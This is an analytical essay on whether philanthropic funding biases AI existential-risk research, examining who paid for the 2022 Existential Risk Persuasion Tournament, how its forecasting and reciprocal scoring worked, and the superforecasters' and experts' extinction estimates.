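# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as a test of funder bias in AI risk research

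## The charge that philanthropic money buys alarm about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise that ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 people how likely humanity is to die out by 2100, and from what causes. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and 3% among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published these figures in July 2023. FRI's main known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends heavily on reducing risks from AI and whose staff had published higher estimates of those risks. The result therefore fits poorly with the charge that philanthropic money pushes AI safety research toward alarming conclusions, and defenders of the field have cited the tournament as evidence against it. However, accounts that say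 Open Philanthropy paid for the tournament itself need correcting, because FRI's report thanked the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker.

### The funder, the institute and the forecasters

Most of the people in this story are connected to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later turned to AI safety. They believe that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to make it follow human instructions and values. By September 2026 that belief had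 made the movement a target in Washington, where the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism."

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is closely aligned with the movement and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of its many programs, alongside global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Its grants to FRI come from a separate forecasting program, which is grouped with the AI and biosecurity programs under global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* gives the purpose of the funding as advancing the science of forecasting and making forecasts more useful for high-stakes policy decisions. The work includes estimating particular existential risks and studying how to forecast such risks at all.

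FRI's chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research produced the word "superforecaster." His Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, and it gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its volunteers. The standard way to rank forecasters is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, so superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a track record on human extinction.

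### How the critics put it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge early and bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023. He borrowed an economists' story about American Prohibition, in which "Baptists" supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and "bootleggers" supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists of AI sincerely fear extinction. His AI bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to shut out smaller competitors. He writes that a cynic would say people who take salaries or grants "to foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. Later in the essay he makes the claim himself, writing of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers that "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

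It is hard to know what "appropriately" means here. Presumably readers should discount a paid researcher's high estimate, but Andreessen doesn't say by how much, or how to treat a low estimate from a researcher on the same payroll. He describes no mechanism by which the pay alters a finding, and his links give little support. One goes to a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and another to a Stanford report that, as the scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out in notes on the essay, found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. To his credit, Andreessen grants that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits.

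Four months later, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology staff in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized that May's open letter on the "risk of extinction from AI." Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on the company's board.

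The critics in that article mostly feared that other AI problems would lose attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers preoccupied with extinction would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and might write licensing rules that entrench the biggest firms. In another Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical AI and biosecurity researchers said that the staffing network was skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety. These complaints don't depend on any study being wrong, since a funder could distort a debate by paying for a great deal of honest research on one subject. But one of Politico's sources, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, did question the extinction scenarios themselves, asking, "What is the likelihood of these claims coming to pass?" The XPT's organizers had asked their forecasters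 much the same question a year earlier.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organizations involved. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. It says these donors have together given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest giver. Weiss-Blatt calls this an "inflated ecosystem" that works from the top down and has no grassroots. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, drew on this research to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. As proof, Sacks cited polls in which 83%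 of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Because the two countries differ in so many other ways, the gap is weak evidence that these grants affected American opinion.

The sums have grown since. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a 2026 blog post, quotes a New York Post story on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion in pledges and Coefficient Giving "at the center." The blogger objects that the group has financial connections to an institute under Trump's former chief of staff, and that its report is largely about the political spending of Anthropic and people close to it. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) puts 2025 giving by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion. These totals measure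 different things over different periods, and effective altruists also fund much work unrelated to AI. The totals show that the donors could influence a field of research, but not whether they influenced any particular finding.

FRI itself came under criticism in October 2026. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student-run *Stanford Review*, describes a planned effort to build public support for slowing AI down and traces the people behind it through old jobs, donations and forum accounts. One of them, Page Hedley, is a senior advisor at FRI, which Wang describes as "majority-funded by Coefficient Giving" and as the owner of an account on the effective altruism movement's online forum. The passage on FRI implicates the institute only through these associations and does not discuss its forecasts.

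The best version of the charge from these two years is in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article about SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. SaferAI's primary funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises on its projects, including the rating method. Contrary to Andreessen's suspicion, the writer's concern is that the ratings might be too kind. The writer acknowledges three downgrades that suggest otherwise, but argues that the "arrangement is the problem, not the output." If an early investor in a drug company funded the institute that evaluates the drug, the writer reasons, the rules would require disclosure even if the evaluations were harsh.

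If that principle is right, it also applies to FRI, whether the estimate is 0.38% or 38%. It is a reason for disclosure and for independent sources of money, and one can accept it fully without believing that any estimate is wrong. Most of the critics also claim that the money makes the research more alarming than it would otherwise be, and that claim can be checked.

### Four claims and what they predict

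A funder could bring this about in at least four ways, which critics tend not to distinguish. It might suppress unwelcome results; shape the questions, sample or framing of a study; choose grantees who already agree with it; or cut off grantees who report that the risk is low. Evidence against one of these may not be evidence against another.

A published low estimate is stronger evidence against funder suppression the less likely a suppressing funder would be to allow it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder bent on suppression would let a low estimate be published one time in five, and a funder with no such aim would do so four times in five. The ratio is then 1/4, and a reader who started at even odds on suppression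 should come down to a one-in-five chance. If both funders would allow publication equally often, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds should stay the same.

Suppression is the easiest of the four to test. If Open Philanthropy suppressed unwelcome results, the XPT's low estimates should have gone unpublished, come out late, or appeared deep in an appendix under a more worrying headline. An investigator would also look for the means, such as a contract that gave the funder a right of review, or drafts that changed after its staff had read them. Prompt and prominent publication would count heavily against the claim, but only if the funder had been in a position to interfere. Even then, the publication of one study would not show whether the funder had suppressed others.

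Shaping is subtler than suppression because it starts before there is a result to suppress. If funding shaped the tournament, we would expect design choices that raise the estimates, such as definitions of disaster broad enough to include more outcomes, recruitment from circles that already worry about AI, and background material that argues one side's case better than the other's. We would also expect a write-up that leads with the experts' 3% and plays down the superforecasters' 0.38%. A low median is some evidence against shaping, but it is weaker than it appears, because the same forecasters might have said 0.05% with neutral materials. Only the design can settle that, so the test has to examine who wrote the questions and who picked the participants, as well as the answers.

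The selection claim has the most support. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood 2026) makes it through satire, imagining a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays "Drone Safety Researchers" to study the threat of superintelligent dogs with thumbs flying drones into people. The researchers all believe this threat is likely. There is also some documentary support. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." But the document also promised ideological diversity and said candidates did not have to share any particular worldview, and spokespeople for both organizations denied screening for beliefs about long-term AI risk. People can also be interested in a risk without thinking it is likely, as Tetlock could be very interested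 in extinction forecasts without knowing what they would turn out to be.

For the XPT, selection predicts that FRI's leaders shared the funder's outlook before they took its money, and that the people they recruited leaned the same way. The second prediction matters more, because FRI was publishing the recruits' forecasts and not its own staff's opinions. A low median among the recruits is therefore modest evidence against selection in this study. It is very little evidence against selection across Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole, because a funder could choose nine grantees out of ten who shared its outlook and the tenth could still publish a median of 0.38%.

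If the funder cuts off researchers who report low risk, FRI's funding should have ended or shrunk after July 2023, or moved to projects unlikely to produce another low number. Larger grants for more of the same kind of forecasting would be hard to reconcile with that prediction. But grant records might show no punishment even if the threat of it works, because researchers who expect to lose their funding may soften their conclusions in advance. FRI did publish, so its leaders either did not fear losing funding or went ahead anyway, but this does not show how less secure grantees behave.

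The four also interact. A funder that selects its grantees well enough never needs to suppress anything, so a lack of suppression doesn't rule out a strong bias in what gets funded.

### The defenders' answer

The funders reply that they pay for work on problems they consider important, as every philanthropist does, and that the concern about AI came before the money. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks," and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Two years earlier, another spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the funders or their grantees were seeking financial gain, and that many of the organization's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the Anthropic investment back into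 philanthropy. Coefficient Giving considers AI safety underfunded for the scale of the risks, and points out that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change mitigation in 2023.

The defenders are right about the order of events. Andreessen himself notes that this is not the first panic about AI, and links to an article on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener died in 1964, two decades before Moskovitz was born. The reply also refutes the crudest form of the charge, that researchers are faking their fear, though the polygraph remark suggests that even Andreessen does not believe this of most of them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the related point to Roytburg that a risk should not be dismissed because some rich people take it seriously.

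Others have questioned the accusers' own interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. These included ties to Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, which funds some of the industry's political advocacy. Johnston concedes that the AI-risk groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism too. The accounts' ties are a fair reason to distrust the accusers' motives, but they don't show whether the accusation is true.

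The main reply comes close to conceding the selection claim. If the concern came before the money, then funders sought out people who were already concerned, which is what Greenwood mocks. Those people can be sincere and their published work can still be an unrepresentative sample of what informed people believe. To answer this, the defenders need a case in which a worried funder paid for research but could not determine its answer by choosing the grantee. A tournament full of outside forecasters looks like such a case, if the worried funder did pay for it.

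## Who paid for the tournament

Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, at least not directly. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, FRI's first working paper, acknowledges only two funders in its first footnote, the Musk Foundation (Elon Musk's private charity) and the Long-Term Future Fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, endorsed the project in the spring of 2022 to help the organizers recruit experts. He told prospective participants that Open Philanthropy had not funded it, but that he had read an internal summary of the plan, found it exciting, and expected to fund later forecasting work informed by the results.

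Still, Open Philanthropy had closer ties to the project than the footnote suggests. It had supported Tetlock's research since 2016, it paid his team to plan a tournament in 2021, and it committed more than $6 million to FRI after the forecasting ended but before the results were released. An Open Philanthropy employee also wrote up the Long-Term Future Fund's grant.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's $200,000

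The Fund is one of four that EA Funds runs for donors in the effective altruism movement. It was small when Tetlock's team applied. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), it had spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. *July 2021*, the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the Fund's next round of grants, lists an award to Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov "to run an existential risk forecasting tournament." The Fund first put the amount at $572,000, then cut it to $200,000 because another donor had covered the other $372,000. Even at $200,000, it was the largest grant of the round and a fifth of the total. Karger and Tetlock also co-wrote the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

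Under the funding proposal, a panel of experts would choose ten long-run questions about existential risk and twenty short-run questions whose answers might give early warning. Experts and superforecasters would forecast all of them. Mixed teams would then write the most persuasive case they could for the superforecasters' median, and would earn more the further they moved the other team's experts toward it. The organizers also planned to show the forecasts to a representative sample of the public and to check the short-run answers after one to three years. In this plan, the superforecasters' median was the better answer, and the experts were supposed to move toward it. A funder hoping for alarming numbers might have preferred that teams argue for the experts' median, although in 2021 nobody knew which group would be more worried.

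Asya Bergal, the Fund's chair, said she backed the tournament because she wanted forecasts that outsiders would find more credible than the best ones available, which she guessed were the odds in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. The credibility would come from the organizers' backgrounds, and above all from Tetlock's reputation. That reputation depends on his reporting what his forecasters say, so the Fund could gain the credibility only by giving up control of the forecasts. This counts against a cynical reading of the grant as a plan to put a famous name behind a frightening number.

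The grant is also evidence against the claim that worried funders choose grantees who already agree with them. Bergal wrote that the three organizers had strong backgrounds in forecasting but were "less well-versed in existential risk." She asked Max Daniel, who chaired another of the four funds, to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people in the field. This arrangement could have influenced the study even though the organizers were outsiders.

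### The Musk Foundation's share

Bergal and colleagues do not name the donor who covered the other $372,000. It was probably the Musk Foundation, since FRI credits only one supporter besides the Fund. If so, Musk's money covered about 65% of the proposed budget. GrantExec's *Musk Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, does not confirm the payment. It lists 20 of the foundation's 31 grants from 2022 in order of size, and shows none between $425,175 for the city of Brownsville, Texas, and $300,000 for a wildlife charity.

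That leaves 2021 as the more likely year. The foundation made 42 grants that year with a median of $1 million, and Intellispect's *Musk Foundation* lists only six of them, all of $4 million or more. The money could also have gone through an intermediary. In 2022 the foundation gave $36 million to Fidelity Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds. These accounts let a donor pass money to charities without the foundation's tax return showing the final recipients. In a February 2022 Bloomberg story, reposted as *Elon Musk donates USD5.7 billion, will work with Igor*, Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofits at Ohio State University, warned that because Musk had used such accounts before, the public might never learn where much of his money went.

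The Igor of that title is Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player active in effective altruism. Musk had enlisted him to consider proposals and keep in contact with grantees. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports that several recipients named Kurganov as their main contact at the foundation, but finds few obvious signs that the movement had affected Musk's giving. The largest gifts of 2021 went to a children's hospital and a prize for removing carbon from the atmosphere. Kurganov could plausibly have connected Tetlock's team with Musk, though that is a guess. The $372,000 would have been about a quarter of one percent of the $160 million the foundation gave away in 2021, so it seems unlikely that Musk followed the results closely.

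### Whose money the Fund was spending

The Fund passes on other people's donations, but the dates make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy paid for part of the tournament through it. In the spring of 2021 the Fund applied for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn. By the time of the tournament grant, it had received $675,000 of Tallinn's money this way, equal to about two-thirds of everything it paid out in that round. It did not apply more widely to large institutions until the second half of 2021, and Bergal and colleagues wrote in their next report that two large grants arrived at the end of the year.

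*EA Funds organisational update* (2023) dates a "sizable grant" from Open Philanthropy to February 2022 and reports that Open Philanthropy supplied a "substantial proportion" of the Fund's budget and all of EA Funds' operating costs over the year to August 2023. The tournament grant came earlier, in July or October 2021 (the Fund's report gives both as payout dates). The $200,000 therefore came mostly from Tallinn and smaller donors, as far as anyone can match dollars to donors. This helps the defenders only a little, because Tallinn is one of the handful of donors whom Weiss-Blatt accuses of inflating the field.

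The Fund and Open Philanthropy were linked more through staff than through money. Bergal became the Fund's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy that April, a few months before the grant. She volunteered for the Fund and stated that her write-ups did not represent her employer's views. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. An Open Philanthropy employee therefore helped decide to fund Tetlock's team, although the money did not come from Open Philanthropy.

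EA Funds and Open Philanthropy later concluded that they had become too entangled. In August 2023 they agreed that Bergal and Daniel would step down as chairs, and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to a limit. EA Funds hoped the change would make its own staff feel "less beholden to Open Phil" and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The critics could fairly cite this as evidence that people inside the movement believed depending on a single large funder might discourage dissent, and reorganized partly for that reason. Neither organization suggested that this dependence had affected any particular study.

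### Open Philanthropy's own grants

Open Philanthropy began supporting Tetlock well before anyone proposed this tournament. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a $500,000 grant in March 2016. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.55 million for "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster," Tetlock's project on a system for group reasoning.

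A different funder, Founders Pledge, paid for the groundwork on existential risk. The charity, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, evaluated Tetlock's proposed work in November 2020 and judged that it could do a great deal of good but was quite likely to fail. Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* describes the paper that its money helped to produce. In that paper, Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov set out ten obstacles to forecasting global catastrophes and proposed a new kind of tournament to deal with them. One of the tournament's tools was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts when the true answer won't be known for decades.

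In October 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the University of Pennsylvania $275,000 for Tetlock's team to plan in detail "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament." Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* says the aim was to learn how to elicit accurate forecasts about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events. That sounds like the XPT, which opened eight months later under the same leader. However, the team already had a fairly complete plan and a budget when it applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Muehlhauser denied the following spring that Open Philanthropy had funded the tournament. Open Philanthropy presents the planning grant as the forerunner of its later grants to FRI.

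The $275,000 planning grant was probably for a larger research program that the XPT would precede. But the same people were planning both within a few months of each other, and they are unlikely to have kept the ideas separate. If all of the grant went to the XPT, Open Philanthropy would have paid about a third of the known total of $847,000.

The next award came after participants had submitted their last forecasts on October 31, 2022. That December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to FRI totaling $6,305,675 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. That is about $2.1 million a year, and the total is eleven times the tournament's proposed budget. The stated purpose was to advance forecasting as a tool for improving public policy and reducing existential risk, including by building a new forecasting platform and testing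 different techniques. Open Philanthropy says it updated the amount in June 2023, a month before the tournament's results came out, so the sum it agreed to in December may have been different.

Open Philanthropy could have known the results by then. FRI had all the forecasts from the start of November and could have worked out the medians in an afternoon. Muehlhauser had also said he wanted later projects to learn from this one. But Open Philanthropy's description of the grants doesn't mention the tournament, and no public record shows that its staff had seen the numbers in December. The June 2023 update is more suggestive, because FRI's long report was due out the next month and must have been nearly finished, but Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change.

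If Open Philanthropy's staff knew the tournament's results when it promised the team $6.3 million in December, then it funded people who had just produced low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. That would be good evidence that it doesn't punish such results. If the staff didn't know, the grants were not a reaction to the results. Without evidence that the staff knew, the defenders shouldn't count the grants in their favor.

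### What "Open Philanthropy-funded" can mean

The phrase accurately describes FRI from December 2022 onward. It may also be partly accurate for the report, because FRI's researchers were still preparing it after Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute began, and a larger budget tends to help all of an institute's work. The phrase is wrong for the forecasting itself, because the organizers had recruited the participants and collected their answers before those grants, with money from two other funders.

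The description seems to come from more than one error. A reader who knows that Open Philanthropy is FRI's main funder will naturally assume that it paid for FRI's best-known study, and the title of the 2021 planning grant appears to confirm this. A reader who checks the footnote and looks up the Long-Term Future Fund can still be misled, because EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* page lists Open Philanthropy as "our largest institutional donor." That was a fair account of the Fund's finances later, but not in the summer of 2021.

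The footnote also deserves some criticism because it doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a strong interest in AI risk, had committed $6.3 million to FRI a few months earlier. FRI did thank whoever paid for the study, as researchers ordinarily do, and nobody was hiding the relationship, since Open Philanthropy lists its grants publicly. But by the disclosure standard that the newsletter article on SaferAI applied to AI safety ratings, FRI should have disclosed the grant next to the other two names.

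### Whether the argument survives the correction

The argument still works only if the funder was worried about AI, and Musk certainly was. In October 2014 he said at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and the following year he gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology. His foundation gave the institute another $4 million in 2021. The foundation's website is only 38 words long, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, and safe AI is among the few interests it lists. But no estimate by Musk of the probability of extinction is known from 2022 or earlier, so we can say only that the superforecasters' 0.38% was probably lower than his own view of the risk.

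The Fund's managers were worried as well, and they too gave no overall number in their reports. In the 2021 report Adam Gleave wrote that a single actor who deployed a powerful but misaligned AI system could, in the extreme case, cause a global catastrophe. Evan Hubinger wrote that the field "absolutely needs more researchers right now." About $630,000 of the $982,469 in that round went to work on AI safety or governance, or to people preparing for it. The nearest thing to an estimate is Bergal's choice of Ord's odds as the best available, and the one in ten he gave for AI is far above the medians of both groups in the tournament. (Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so part of the gap comes from the definition.)

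However, these funders may not have needed a high estimate. A member of EA Funds' staff wrote in 2023 that many of the Fund's grants are probably cost-effective only if there is a "non-trivial probability" of a large-scale catastrophe from AI or biology within 20 to 100 years. Someone who cares about every future generation could easily consider a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 non-trivial. A funder who thinks that way has little reason to suppress a low estimate, so we learn less from FRI publishing one.

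A weak version of the argument still applies to the funders in the footnote. They were worried about AI, and the forecasts they paid for came out low. However, the Fund had paid its $200,000 long before there were any results, and the Musk Foundation's share was tiny by the foundation's standards, so neither was in a good position to make trouble for FRI in July 2023.

Open Philanthropy was paying for much of FRI's future work. The defenders would have a stronger case if they dropped the claim that it paid for the tournament and argued that FRI published low estimates of AI risk while depending on a funder whose staff had published higher ones. That is true, and it is evidence about whether grantees dare to report unwelcome results. It is not evidence about whether Open Philanthropy shaped the tournament, unless the planning money gave it a way to do so. FRI also had less to lose than most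 grantees would, because it had just secured three years of funding.

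## How the tournament worked and what its participants estimated

The estimates of 0.38% and 3% came from four months of written argument on an online platform. The organizers wanted everyone to forecast the same events. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined extinction as the death of all humans or a fall in population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

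Both definitions are narrow enough to exclude a future in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of machines, which Ord would call an existential catastrophe. A funder trying to raise the risk estimates would have wanted that future included.

### Four stages and 169 people

Every participant had to estimate the chances of disaster from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. In the first stage, participants worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams to compare reasoning and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, participants read the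 other teams' forecasts and made their last updates. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

The organizers paid for good arguments as well as good forecasts. Participants voted on which teammates' comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. For questions that would resolve sooner, the organizers held part of their grant in escrow to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. The 2021 proposal would have paid teams for moving experts toward the superforecasters' median, but the prizes Karger describes did not favor moving forecasts in either direction. A team of like-minded people might still vote for whoever best defends what they already believe.

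Published accounts give different numbers of participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, opens her post with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a table in the same post gives medians for 88 superforecasters. *Deep Analysis*, in which the AI model Claude compared FRI's working paper with the later journal article, quotes a footnote in the article saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. A reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. These rates match the footnote only if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, which also suggests that Hadshar's opening numbers are reversed.

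Fewer than half of those 80 experts specialized in AI. The much-quoted 3% is the median of 29 people.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Brier scores don't work for a question about 2100. Suppose humanity survives. A forecaster who gave extinction 0.38% would score (0.0038 − 0)² ≈ 0.00001, and one who gave it 3% would score (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, they differ by less than a thousandth of a point, and they couldn't be calculated until 78 years after the tournament. If humanity dies out, nobody will be alive to receive the bonus. Good early indicators are also hard to find, according to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the design paper that Founders Pledge helped to fund.

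The organizers instead used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant gave a personal estimate and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. The organizers rewarded the predictions that came closest to those groups' actual answers.

In a simplified example with two invented participants, Ana believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but she predicts that the median estimate will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among experts. Ben believes the chance is 0.4% and predicts medians of 0.4% and 1%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. The squared errors, in percentage points, add up to 0.12² + 1² ≈ 1.01 for Ana and 0.02² + 2² ≈ 4.00 for Ben. Ana wins even though her own estimate is far above both medians, because only her predictions of the medians are scored.

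The method is supposed to help because predicting what careful, informed people will conclude requires working through the evidence they would use. The choice of target group is therefore crucial. Karger points out that if you had to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a complex topic, you might just say 50%, whatever you believed.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned members of the public, about 500 per group, to forecast with no reward for accuracy, with a reward for accuracy, or with a reward for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded one. This is decent evidence that the method works on the kind of question superforecasters are known to answer well, but weaker evidence that it works on extinction, where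 the group whose answers are being predicted has no track record either.

The rewards also did not apply to the headline figures, although Hadshar calls the long-run forecasts incentivized. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the report mainly presents participants' own estimates, and that the incentives applied only to the predictions about other people. The 0.38% and the 3% are what participants said they believed after far more reading and argument than a survey allows, but no money depended on those answers.

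Participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to be less worried about AI. Among the best fifth of each group at this task, Hadshar reports a median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the second figure is unreliable because it comes from only five people. Karger and colleagues also report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may reflect poor judgment that also made their own forecasts worse, or just the common tendency to assume that others think as we do. A skeptic with that tendency would have guessed the superforecasters' median roughly right without any special insight. Superforecasters did better in reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, not at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community whose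 members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### The estimates

The median estimates of AI risk below come from 30 AI experts for catastrophe, 29 AI experts for extinction, and 88 superforecasters for both.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
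| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

On extinction by 2030 the two groups differ by a factor of 200, though both numbers are tiny. By 2100 the factor is about eight. Most of that remaining gap concerns whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. If we divide each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure, we get roughly the chance that a catastrophe would finish humanity off, and here the groups are close: about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. (Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

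Both groups rated AI the largest single source of extinction risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, while nuclear experts put it at about 0.5%. Experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004% for natural dangers such as asteroids, for which there is a long geological record, so the experts did not give higher estimates for every risk.

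For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds. For catastrophe, the medians were 9% and 20%. The superforecasters' separate figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% total. Participants answered the question about the total separately, and medians don't have to add up, but a discrepancy this large suggests that the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.8% isn't very meaningful.

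### If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transform the world just as profoundly. The median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Hadshar gives the estimates without the assumption as 0.225% and 2%, so the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. For extinction by 2200, the conditional estimates were 3% and 7%.

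To make the comparison fair, Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians using only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered the later survey, so the baselines are lower than the familiar 0.38% and 3%. Leaving out ten superforecasters moved the group's median by at most five places in the ranking but cut it by about 40%. Forecasts near the middle must therefore have been far apart, and a slightly different group of superforecasters could have produced a noticeably different median.

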